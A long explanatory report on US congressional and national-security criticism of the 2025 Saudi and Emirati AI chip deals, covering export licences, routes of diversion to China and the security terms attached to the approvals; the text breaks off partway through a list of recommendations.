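# Congressional and national-security criticism of the AI chip deals announced at the Saudi-US Investment Forum in 2025

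## What was announced in Riyadh, and who in Congress objected?

The Saudi-US Investment Forum was a business conference in Riyadh on 13 May 2025, the first day of President Donald Trump's tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). At the forum, US technology companies announced large sales of artificial intelligence (AI) chips to Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, had launched that month. On 15 May, in Abu Dhabi, the US and Emirati governments announced a separate agreement on a very large AI campus. By 19 May, twelve Democrats in Congress had protested against the deals, and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China had called for safeguards.

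The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies use to train and run AI models. Nvidia, a US company, makes the most sought-after ones. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022 to hold back AI work that could serve the Chinese military. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reports that it extended the restrictions in 2023 to countries including the UAE, for fear that China would get chips through intermediaries. The Gulf deals revived that concern on a much larger scale.

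### The Humain deals and the Emirati campus

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the largest Saudi deal at the forum, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA to Sell Saudi Arabia 18,000 AI Chips For 'New Industrial Revolution'*. The buyer, Humain, would start with 18,000 GB300 chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. NVIDIA (2025) gave no firm count for Humain's five-year plan, which was to build data centres of up to 500 megawatts with "several hundred thousand" Nvidia GPUs.

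AMD, Nvidia's main US rival, announced that it and Humain would invest up to $10 billion in another 500 megawatts over five years. AMD (2025) did not say how many chips this would involve. AMD (2026) announced on 31 August 2026 that its chips were serving Humain's customers, with up to 250 megawatts more to follow from 2027. In *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption*, Amazon and Humain promised "$5 billion-plus" for a zone of Amazon cloud infrastructure in the kingdom, on top of the $5.3 billion that Amazon was already spending on data centres there.

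The White House presented all this as part of a Saudi promise to invest $600 billion in the United States. Its *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) lists examples, including $20 billion from the Saudi firm DataVolt for AI data centres and energy infrastructure in the US, but does not list Nvidia's sale to Humain.

The Emirati agreement was between governments. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 would build a 5-gigawatt campus, starting with 1 gigawatt, and US companies would help run it. The full campus would have ten times the capacity in Nvidia's plan with Humain. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* does not specify a number of chips and leaves the follow-up to a working group. The numbers that alarmed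 Congress came from leaks. Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* described a draft that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027 and possibly 2030, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to US companies.

None of these announcements authorized any chip shipments. Sellers still needed an export licence, which is permission from the Commerce Department to send a controlled item to a named buyer or country, even though the department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May, the day of the forum. The Biden administration had issued that rule in January 2025, and companies were to comply from 15 May. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that the rule would have required a licence worldwide for certain advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the export of model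 weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The rule would also have capped chip sales to most countries. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department called the rule burdensome, told its officers not to enforce it and promised a replacement.

The older export controls stayed in place. That week the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that grants and enforces export licences, issued guidance that the Gulf deals needed its approval, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*. The UAE has since gained an exemption that Saudi Arabia did not share. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempted approved parties. For now these are G42 and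 its affiliate Core42, and their approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*.

### A week of objections

Both leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had reacted by 13 May. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, its ranking Democrat, responded to reports of coming deals by warning that such deals could "siphon" US technology to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia*. He said he wanted the world to adopt American AI, with "strict national security safeguards", and called for stronger export controls in law.

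John Moolenaar of Michigan, the committee's Republican chairman, posted on X that "deals like this require scrutiny and verifiable guardrails". He recalled his earlier warnings about G42 and asked for safeguards "before more agreements move forward". Fox News (2025) later presented the post as a response to both the Saudi and Emirati deals. But Hawkins and colleagues had already quoted it on 13 May in a report on the Emirati draft, and the company it names is G42. The post is therefore weak evidence that Moolenaar objected specifically to the Humain sale.

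Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, criticized the deals on the Senate floor on Thursday 15 May, according to *Schumer, Gillibrand blast GOP on AI chip deal and Medicaid cut proposal* (2025). He said "we have no clarity" on how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips from China. He also claimed that when foreign countries hold American chips, the Chinese Communist Party gets them "sooner or later". In the passages that Fox News quoted, he gave no example from either country.

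The first detailed criticism of the deals came on 16 May in a joint statement by seven Democrats: Senators Mark Warner, Chris Coons, Jeanne Shaheen, Jack Reed and Mark Kelly, and Representatives Jim Himes and Raja Krishnamoorthi. Several were their party's senior members on the intelligence, armed services and foreign relations committees. In *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI* (2025), published by Warner's office, they wrote that the deals lacked "credible security assurances" and would give top chips to G42 despite its record of work with China. They wanted exports to go only to trusted companies, "in reasonable numbers" and under credible security standards, but did not ask for a ban. They offered to work with the administration on this approach.

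Three days later, Schumer and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts led a letter making a firmer request to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Reed, Warner, Coons, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Van Hollen and Elissa Slotkin also signed. In the letter, which they released with *Trump’s Middle East Chip Deals Are the ‘Art Of The Steal’*, the eight senators wrote that they "strongly urge" the secretaries to reconsider the deals (Senate Democrats, 2025). They wanted guardrails on human rights and on re-export to Russia and China. They also objected to the loss of chips and data centres, and suggested that the real gains went to the president through his family's cryptocurrencies.

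They overstated one of their charges when they called the deals and the end of the Diffusion Rule a "breathtaking rollback" of restrictions that had helped to keep the US lead. The Diffusion Rule had not yet helped, because its compliance date never arrived, and an earlier licence requirement still covered the Gulf. The administration gave up a cap on future sales, which matters a good deal for orders that run over five years, but the government could still refuse any of those orders.

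The administration insisted that the Emirati agreement contained safeguards, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis* (2025), but did not respond to requests for comment on the Saudi deal.

### Were there "millions" of chips?

The eight senators wrote that the president had announced deals to sell "millions of the world's most advanced chips" to the two countries. The figures available at the time were these:

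| Buyer | Basis | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Humain, first phase | Nvidia's announcement | 18,000 GB300s |
| Humain, over five years | Nvidia's announcement | "several hundred thousand" |
| Humain, from AMD | AMD's announcement | none stated (500 megawatts) |
| UAE, all buyers | leaked draft | 500,000 a year |
| G42's share of that | leaked draft | 100,000 a year |

The Saudi deals fall far short of millions of chips. The Emirati draft, which nobody had announced, would provide 1.5 million if it ran from 2025 to 2027 and 3 million if it ran to 2030. The total therefore reaches two million only if the draft ran to 2030, or if Humain's "several hundred thousand" is read generously and added to the 1.5 million. The Japan Times was more careful in its report on the letter, saying that the agreements opened the way to tens of thousands of chips and that the administration might approve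 over a million more.

One way to reach the senators' number easily is to count in H100s, an Nvidia chip from the previous generation. Hawkins and colleagues put G42's share over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s. If that was a fifth of the total, the whole draft deal came to between 5 and 7.5 million H100-equivalents. But the senators wrote about the most advanced chips, and they attributed to the president an announcement he had not made.

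### Where the parties differed

In January 2025 the two parties' leaders on the Select Committee, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, had written jointly to the Biden administration to support the coming Diffusion Rule and ask it to deny advanced chips to any country with a Chinese military base. The letter, in the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Express Support and Call For Redlines Against Doing Business* (2025), also described demand for American AI as a chance to pry countries and companies "out of Beijing's orbit", an idea that the Trump administration's defenders would later use.

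In their May 2025 statements, they each accepted the spread of American AI and asked for safeguards. They split when Democrats, in the joint statement and the letter, objected to the deals themselves, arguing that they gave up too many chips for too little in return and hurt American buyers. Moolenaar made none of those arguments in his post and did not ask anyone to reconsider a deal.

Party loyalty explains only part of this. The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs* reported that Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick in July 2025 to challenge the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. He was willing to oppose the administration when the buyer was Chinese, but when the risk was that China would gain access through someone else, he tended to praise the direction of policy and ask for tighter rules. In the House Select Committee on China's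 *Moolenaar* (2026), for example, he called the administration "right" to block sales to Chinese companies outside mainland China and promoted his own bill. Democrats took a harder line. By February 2026, Warren was urging the Senate to call for a reversal of the Emirati chip sales, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

### Chips and data centres leaving the United States

The Democrats also objected that American companies could not use chips sent to Riyadh or Abu Dhabi, a concern that would apply even if none of the chips reached China.

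The eight senators argued that chips were scarce and that filling the Gulf orders would probably push American start-ups down the queue. They cited reports that Nvidia's Blackwell processors had a backlog until the end of 2025 and that OpenAI had run out of GPUs. Their reasoning is sound as long as Nvidia sells every chip it can make. But the Commerce Department did not announce approval for Humain's chips until November 2025, so a backlog reported to last until the end of that year is weak evidence about deliveries to Humain in 2026 and after.

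Hawkins and colleagues compared G42's total share with the number of chips in a single giant data centre that Meta was planning in Louisiana. By that measure, the full Emirati draft was equivalent to about five such sites, and Humain's first 18,000 chips to perhaps a sixteenth of one. The scarcity argument is therefore a serious objection to the Emirati draft but barely applies to the opening phase in Saudi Arabia.

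Critics also worried that the AI industry would move overseas in the long run. The seven Democrats warned that the United States could come to depend on the Middle East for AI as it depends on Taiwan for advanced semiconductors. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Axios that foreign governments subsidise a technology until companies relocate, as happened with flat screens, semiconductors and solar power. He expected US companies to remain the largest users of chips in the region, but asked how much control anyone has over servers "thousands of miles away in the desert". In The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, feared a race in which every AI company feels pressure to build in the Gulf because its competitors do.

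The administration had a partial answer to criticism of the Emirati deal. Under the agreement, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as its own. This answers the complaint about location if the American sites are additional to what companies would have built anyway. It does not ease the chip shortage, because the matching data centres would need chips too. On the Saudi side, the White House could point to DataVolt's $20 billion, but it announced no matching requirement.

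Supporters also stressed American ownership of the hardware. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). This helps answer the fear that Emirati firms would pass chips on, but it comes close to conceding the offshoring argument, since critics had predicted that American companies would build abroad.

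### Would China have filled the gap?

Sacks defended the deals on X by asking, "does China wish it had made these deals?" He thought the answer was obviously yes, and that Trump had made them before China could. Two days before the Emirati announcement, he had written that China was catching up fast and that the country whose network of partners grew fastest would win. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly backed him. On this view, if the US had refused the deals, Gulf buyers would have turned to Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend processors compete with Nvidia's, and the region would have built its AI on Chinese equipment.

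The seven Democrats replied that China "cannot and will not" fill the gap, because its chips are worse and it makes fewer of them in total than the deals offered.

They have good support on quality. In his July 2025 letter, Moolenaar described even the H20, which Nvidia could sell to China, as far beyond anything China makes. Fox Business' *Schumer accuses Trump of 'selling out America'* reports that in December 2025 a congressional committee cited analysis that Nvidia's H200 has 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the best Chinese chip. The GB300 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell, so it is further ahead still.

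The case is weaker on quantity. The seven gave no production figures. The office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, made the same claim in support of his bill with Coons, saying that China cannot produce enough AI chips of the quality it needs and relies on smuggling or legal imports. If so, every processor Huawei sent to Riyadh would be one fewer for Chinese laboratories, and large exports would hurt China. But the claim comes from politicians who want tighter controls, and comparing individual chips cannot establish how many a country makes or exports. China also would not have to match the Gulf deals in full to gain a foothold, since a few large installations might be enough.

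The answer may also not hold for long. China's chip shortage in 2025 is a good reason to think that the Gulf had no alternative supplier that year, but Humain's plans run to 2030, and the shortage is weak evidence about supply that far ahead. At a House hearing in November 2025, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that China was still buying the equipment it needs to make chips, Medill on the Hill reported.

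On the day of the forum, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies of the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including specific Huawei Ascend models. The warning weakened the administration's own argument, because a Gulf buyer who turned to Huawei would have ended up with an inferior product and legal trouble with the United States.

If the critics are right about Chinese supply, Washington had the leverage to ask for more. That supports seeking better terms, as the seven Democrats requested, more than it supports canceling the deals. Some US officials seem to have thought the same about the UAE. The Star reported that the plan had at one point been to approve around 100,000 chips a year, and some officials felt that the United States got too little for raising the number to 500,000.

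### The approvals of November 2025

Humain waited six months for a decision on the chips. In November 2025 the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, visited Washington, where a second US-Saudi investment forum took place. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) presents the agreements of that visit as building on those of May, and news reports sometimes conflate the two sets. The Commerce Department made the chip decision separately, on 19 November.

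The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, or 70,000 in total, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) makes clear that the limit is on computing power, so the number of processors depends on the model. Humain's limit was nearly double the first phase that Nvidia had announced in May, but still a small part of the five-year plan. G42's was about a third of its share for one year under the leaked draft.

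The next day, Krishnamoorthi called the decision "an extraordinary national security mistake" and demanded an immediate briefing on how the administration would keep the technology from serving Beijing (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi*, 2025). In May, he had asked for safeguards without rejecting the deals outright.

Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California, the ranking Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on South and Central Asia, raised the approvals at the hearing on chipmaking equipment where Ball testified. Medill on the Hill reported that she criticised the sale of 70,000 chips and said that national security "should also never be for sale". She also asked for a classified briefing on the Saudi part, according to Citizen Portal's *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), an AI-written summary of the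 recording that carries a warning about possible errors.

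## How could US chips or AI models reach China through Saudi Arabia and the Gulf?

Schumer said that the Chinese Communist Party gets American chips "sooner or later", but he did not explain how. A buyer could resell or smuggle the chips. A Chinese company could rent time on chips that stay in the Gulf. A spy or an insider could copy the weights of a model running in a Gulf data centre. Chinese staff, students or research partners could use the machines or take home what they learned there. US law treated these four routes very differently in 2025, and Saudi Arabia's ties with China matter far more for some of them than for others.

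### Resale and smuggling

In 2025, sending an advanced chip to China required a licence, even for a Saudi buyer who had received the chip legally. Smugglers therefore have to lie about the customer. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method used in four cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. A front company buys the hardware from a US supplier, the paperwork names a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the shipment on to China. Prosecutors charged eleven people, and two have pleaded guilty.

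In a much larger case that became public in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people at Super Micro Computer, a US server maker, with smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Select Committee on China, 2026) describes how the alleged smugglers loosened serial-number labels with a hair dryer and stuck them on fake server boxes to convince US inspectors that the chips were still in Southeast Asia. If the allegations are true, an inspector who checks labels can miss smuggling on this scale. Humain's chips should at least be easier to audit, because they will be in a few large sites rather than with a string of resellers.

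The US government has since tightened the rules on who can buy chips. In June 2026 it blocked sales to Chinese companies outside mainland China, so a Chinese firm's Riyadh office cannot buy chips that its head office is barred from buying. Moolenaar argued for this in a statement for the House Select Committee on China, saying that Chinese security law binds a Chinese company wherever it operates. In November 2026 BIS added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unusually high, meaning that a chip could pass to a buyer, user or country that the licence does not allow. Saudi Arabia is not on that list, but sellers already needed a licence to ship there.

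Congress was by then investigating Nvidia itself. In the Select Committee on China's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026), three Republican committee chairmen said they wanted answers on Nvidia's role in letting "dangerous PRC actors" use its best chips. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, over possible export violations. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

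Jensen Huang, now Nvidia's former chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026 he gave House committees an 11-hour interview, which the two parties described differently. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), written by the Republican majority, he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, but would not say whether he stood by his earlier remarks. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang "admitted under oath" that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. The Republican account is safer to rely on, because it claims less and the Republicans had no wish to spare him. Huang said in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted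 chips.

No public smuggling case appears to involve Saudi Arabia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes transit points in Southeast Asia. The lack of Saudi cases is only mildly reassuring, because Washington did not approve Humain's chips until November 2025 and there has been little Saudi hardware to smuggle. Cases also take a long time to surface. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, a year and a half before the government confirmed a criminal investigation. The size of the whole trade is also unknown. Moolenaar cited estimates from tens of thousands of chips to several hundred thousand.

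### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips that it does not own and that stay in a foreign data centre. It can open an account with the data centre, perhaps through a subsidiary, upload its data, run the training and download the finished weights.

In 2025 it was mostly legal for Chinese companies to use US chips remotely. Export controls governed where chips went and put few limits on who used them over a network. Moolenaar said in April 2026 that Chinese companies were building billion-dollar supercomputers in countries like Malaysia and using them remotely. The government could still attach conditions to individual licences, and did so for Humain, which agreed not to allow the training of Chinese frontier models on its computing capacity, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

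A general rule followed on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to any overseas data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Operators must identify their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. But a firm can train a language model on the same kind of chip that runs a recommender, so an operator who relies on the exemption must also know what the customer uses the chips for.

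Inspectors would struggle to detect a Chinese company using the chips remotely, because all the servers would still be in the data center. They would need customer records, payment trails or usage logs, and even those might not identify the real user if a shell company had signed the contract.

The Chinese cloud business in Saudi Arabia matters mainly for this route, because it brings companies with a use for US chips close to where the chips are. Defense One's *How China's tech giants wired the Gulf* describes a joint company of Alibaba Cloud and Saudi Telecom whose data centres in Riyadh serve ministries and banks. Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports further expansion around the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh in September 2026. ByteDance's cloud arm, BytePlus, is to build physical cloud infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, its first in the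 Middle East, with the Saudi operator Mobily, and Tencent Cloud obtained a licence to serve government and financial clients. This is not evidence that these companies use restricted US chips.

That week, Humain itself commissioned an Arabic-language model from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. The deal gives China no computing power if MiniMax trains the model on its own machines. But if MiniMax trains it in Humain's data centres, a Chinese company will be using US chips, and someone will have to decide whether an Arabic model counts as a "frontier" one under Humain's promise. Semafor did not report where the training will happen. Humain also plans to offer customers Chinese open-source models on its Saudi servers, which would help Chinese developers win users but would not give them chips to train on.

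### Copying model weights

An American company that serves Gulf customers from a Gulf data centre may load its model weights onto servers there, where an intruder or a disloyal employee could copy them. The owner still has the originals, so the theft may go unnoticed unless someone spots unusual outgoing traffic or a rival model later behaves suspiciously like the stolen one.

Stealing model weights is a crime under trade-secret law, but in 2025 a US company did not need a specific export licence to install a closed model in Riyadh. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required such a licence. BIS formally removed that rule from the regulations in November 2026, and the summary of the removal rule includes no new control on weights.

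Saudi Arabia's most important tie to China here is in telecommunications. Rumley (2025) notes in *Unpacking the China File in U.S.-Saudi Relations* that much of the kingdom's network relies on Huawei and other Chinese firms. Controlling the network outside a data centre would not by itself give Huawei the files inside, especially if the operator encrypts them, but it might help an intruder watch the traffic or hide a transfer. Defense One reports that Gulf officials respond that layered firewalls and on-site inspection rights give them enough control. The stakes may soon rise, because Elon Musk's company xAI announced at LEAP that it plans to build its first data centre outside the US in Saudi Arabia.

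Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had proposed a simple test for this risk in their January 2025 letter to the Biden administration. In the text quoted by Axios, any country that "hosts Huawei cloud computing infrastructure" should face restrictions on access to the weights of closed models that have both civilian and military uses. Applied to Saudi Arabia, it works as follows:

1. Does the country host Huawei cloud infrastructure? It does. Huawei announced the opening of a cloud data centre in Riyadh on 4 September 2023.
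2. Which technology does the test then restrict? It restricts closed model weights. It would not stop Nvidia from selling chips to Humain.
3. Does the separate test for chips apply? The letter would deny advanced chips to a country that has a Chinese military base, or that has comparable agreements to host Chinese forces regularly or to host Chinese intelligence capabilities. Rumley reports joint naval drills since 2019 and port calls by Chinese warships, but no base. Saudi Arabia would probably pass, depending on how often is "regularly".

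Under the standard that both leaders of the committee set four months before the Riyadh forum, the chip sales could go ahead, but the kingdom should not have had free access to the best American models. The test is crude because it would deny a country that access over a Huawei site with no connection to the data centre that holds the weights. The quoted passage also leaves unclear what happens when an American company keeps its own weights on its own servers in Riyadh, which is the case that matters for xAI.

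China can also copy American models without using the Gulf. Moolenaar told the April hearing that Chinese laboratories extract information from US models through unauthorised "distillation", training a new model on an existing model's answers, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all verified this. Distillation produces an imitation, not the original model's weights, so stolen weights would still be worth more.

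### Staff, students and research partners

People with a legitimate reason to be in a laboratory or data centre are the hardest to guard against. A visiting researcher with an account on a cluster can use it to run work for Chinese organisations, and an engineer can learn how to build and operate a cluster.

US export law generally treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if the release happens in Riyadh. But the controls don't cover published research or most of what a student learns in an ordinary course. The summary of the November 2026 rule lists no change on this point. A student's unauthorised computing job looks much like an authorised one, so a university or company would have to vet its people and read its usage logs to notice a breach.

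The strongest Saudi evidence concerns the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), which leads the kingdom's work on AI and quantum computing. Rumley cites a 2024 *New York Times* investigation that found dozens of Chinese students there from universities linked to the Chinese military. These students could pass technology to China, although their presence does not prove that any have done so. Rumley recommends removing Chinese personnel from KAUST and from data centres that receive US chips. The Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain, also has a $207 million joint venture with SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, for the planned city of Neom.

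Some of the ties that critics mention do not give China access to US chips or models through any of the four routes. The oil company Aramco runs the Chinese model DeepSeek in its data centres, but this does not send American technology to China. Its venture arm joined a $400 million investment round in the Chinese start-up Zhipu, which provided money rather than chips. Saudi Arabia has reportedly bought armed drones, ballistic missiles and air defences from China, and signed about $4 billion in new arms deals with Chinese firms in 2022. These purchases are relevant to how far Washington should trust the Saudi government, and to the test for military bases, but they do not give China access to GPUs.

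### The Emirati record

Congress had made a more specific complaint about the UAE well before the 2025 deals. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to investigate G42. The letter, quoted by the Washington Institute, a think tank, accused G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, of working with a network of companies that "materially support" the Chinese military's use of civilian technology. G42 had also partnered with BGI Genomics, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company in 2021. G42 replied that it operated within strict compliance and ethical limits.

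The pressure had some effect. In February 2024 G42 announced that its investment arm had sold all its stakes in Chinese companies, including an estimated $100 million in TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Two months later Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42. But control of the Chinese holdings then passed to a new investment vehicle under G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who is also the UAE's national security adviser, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. The vehicle was Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Owning ByteDance shares does not itself send chips to China, but the transfer weakens the divestment as evidence that G42's leadership had chosen the American side.

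In a July 2024 letter to the White House, Moolenaar and Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They asked for an official intelligence assessment before Microsoft sent any further sensitive technology. The letter does not name those entities, so the charge is hard to check.

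The UAE handles about 60% of Chinese trade going to the Middle East and North Africa, according to its foreign ministry, and a busy re-export hub is a good place to hide a smuggled shipment. Its telecom company Etisalat hired Huawei to build 5G towers, which raises the same worry about network access as in Saudi Arabia. The UAE would also have more trouble than Saudi Arabia with the January 2025 test for chips, because US authorities said in 2021 that China was building a military facility at Khalifa Port in Abu Dhabi. The UAE said the facility was civilian and that work on it had stopped.

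### Would Gulf buyers risk their supply?

Defenders of the deals can answer that a Gulf government has too much to lose. Only the United States can supply top chips in large numbers, as Lawfare notes, so a buyer caught cheating could be left with obsolete data centres within a few years. BIS made the threat more explicit in its November 2026 rule, which lists what it may do to countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and temporary export bans on the people and firms involved.

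Past behaviour gives this argument some support, and the Emirati and Saudi governments know that Washington will walk away from a deal. G42 sold its Chinese stakes under pressure. The discovery at Khalifa Port helped derail Emirati talks on buying F-35 fighter jets, and in 2023 the US arms maker RTX abandoned a joint project with a Saudi defence firm over the firm's ties to China and Russia.

The threat works best against decisions made by a country's leaders. It does much less to deter a reseller, a bribed technician or a student, none of whom has a national AI programme to lose, and it works only if Washington can detect the breach. It also hasn't persuaded either country to end its ties with China. An adviser to the Emirati president said in 2022 that the UAE had "no interest in choosing sides between great powers", and the Saudi deals with BytePlus, Tencent and MiniMax came less than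 a year after Humain's chip approval. A senior Saudi official in the AI industry said in 2024 that the kingdom would divest from China if the United States asked, and Rumley's advice was to "call his bluff".

### What would the Gulf route add for China?

The case against the Gulf deals became harder to make when the administration began approving sales to China itself. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licence records showing that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) names Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, among the approved buyers. BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, including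 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

The committee's announcement names only the makers, Nvidia and AMD, not the models. Most of the chips were probably Nvidia's H200 and similar models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) opened case-by-case approval for the H200 and AMD's MI325X in January 2026. The bureau's limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth exclude the GB300, the chip Washington uses as the unit for counting its Gulf approvals.

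Hawkins and colleagues estimated that G42's share of the leaked Emirati draft, 100,000 chips a year, was equivalent to 1 to 1.5 million H100s in total. Over three years, that makes each chip worth at most five H100s, so Humain's whole allowance of 35,000 chips would equal no more than 175,000 H100s. If the 879,000 chips that Washington had approved for direct sale to China were all H200s, which are at least as good as H100s, losing access to every chip in Saudi Arabia would deprive China of roughly a fifth as much computing power at most.

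But US records mark the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Since then, ByteDance and Tencent have each received about 10,000, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, which also reports that Beijing wanted the hardware kept in Hong Kong.

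The Gulf could therefore still offer Chinese companies two things that direct sales do not: Blackwell chips, which they cannot legally buy, and computing power they can rent in a finished data centre without waiting for Beijing to let the hardware in. The two known deliveries come to about 2% of the approved total, so a Chinese laboratory short of chips still had good reason to look abroad.

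## Were the safeguards strong enough?

Officials defending the Gulf deals in May 2025 could cite security promises from the UAE but very little from Saudi Arabia. The White House said the UAE had committed to align its national-security regulations with American ones and to protect US technology from diversion. The announcements about Humain covered funding, power capacity and chips, but included no comparable security commitment.

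Security terms for Humain first appeared with the export approvals of November 2025. The Commerce Department made the approvals, for up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents each, conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The present tense suggests that the two sides were still settling details when the department announced its decision. The statement does not list the requirements or the consequences of breaking them. The most specific publicly known term is the promise, reported by Semafor, not to allow the training of Chinese frontier models.

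US export law routinely keeps licence details confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how strict Humain's licences are. But the law also lets a congressional committee obtain those details and publish them in the national interest, as Mast did in November 2026 with the licences for China. A committee could do the same with Humain's.

The unpublished terms also mattered more than usual. BIS had held since 2009 that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So for a year after the approvals, those terms were the main legal barrier to Humain renting chips to a Chinese laboratory.

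### What the critics asked for

Moolenaar set out the most detailed congressional standard in a letter to Lutnick on 27 June 2025, which the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) published. It is a friendly letter. It praises the Emirati deal and offers advice on that deal and "similar agreements with other partners", but does not name Saudi Arabia. Moolenaar made eight recommendations:

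1. Trade access to AI for investment and supply chains. Rich partners would match their own projects with investment in US infrastructure, and others could replace China as a source of rare earths or components.
2. Require location verification. Advanced chips would report which city or state they are in, and manufacturers would tell the Commerce Department about tampering or diversion to China.
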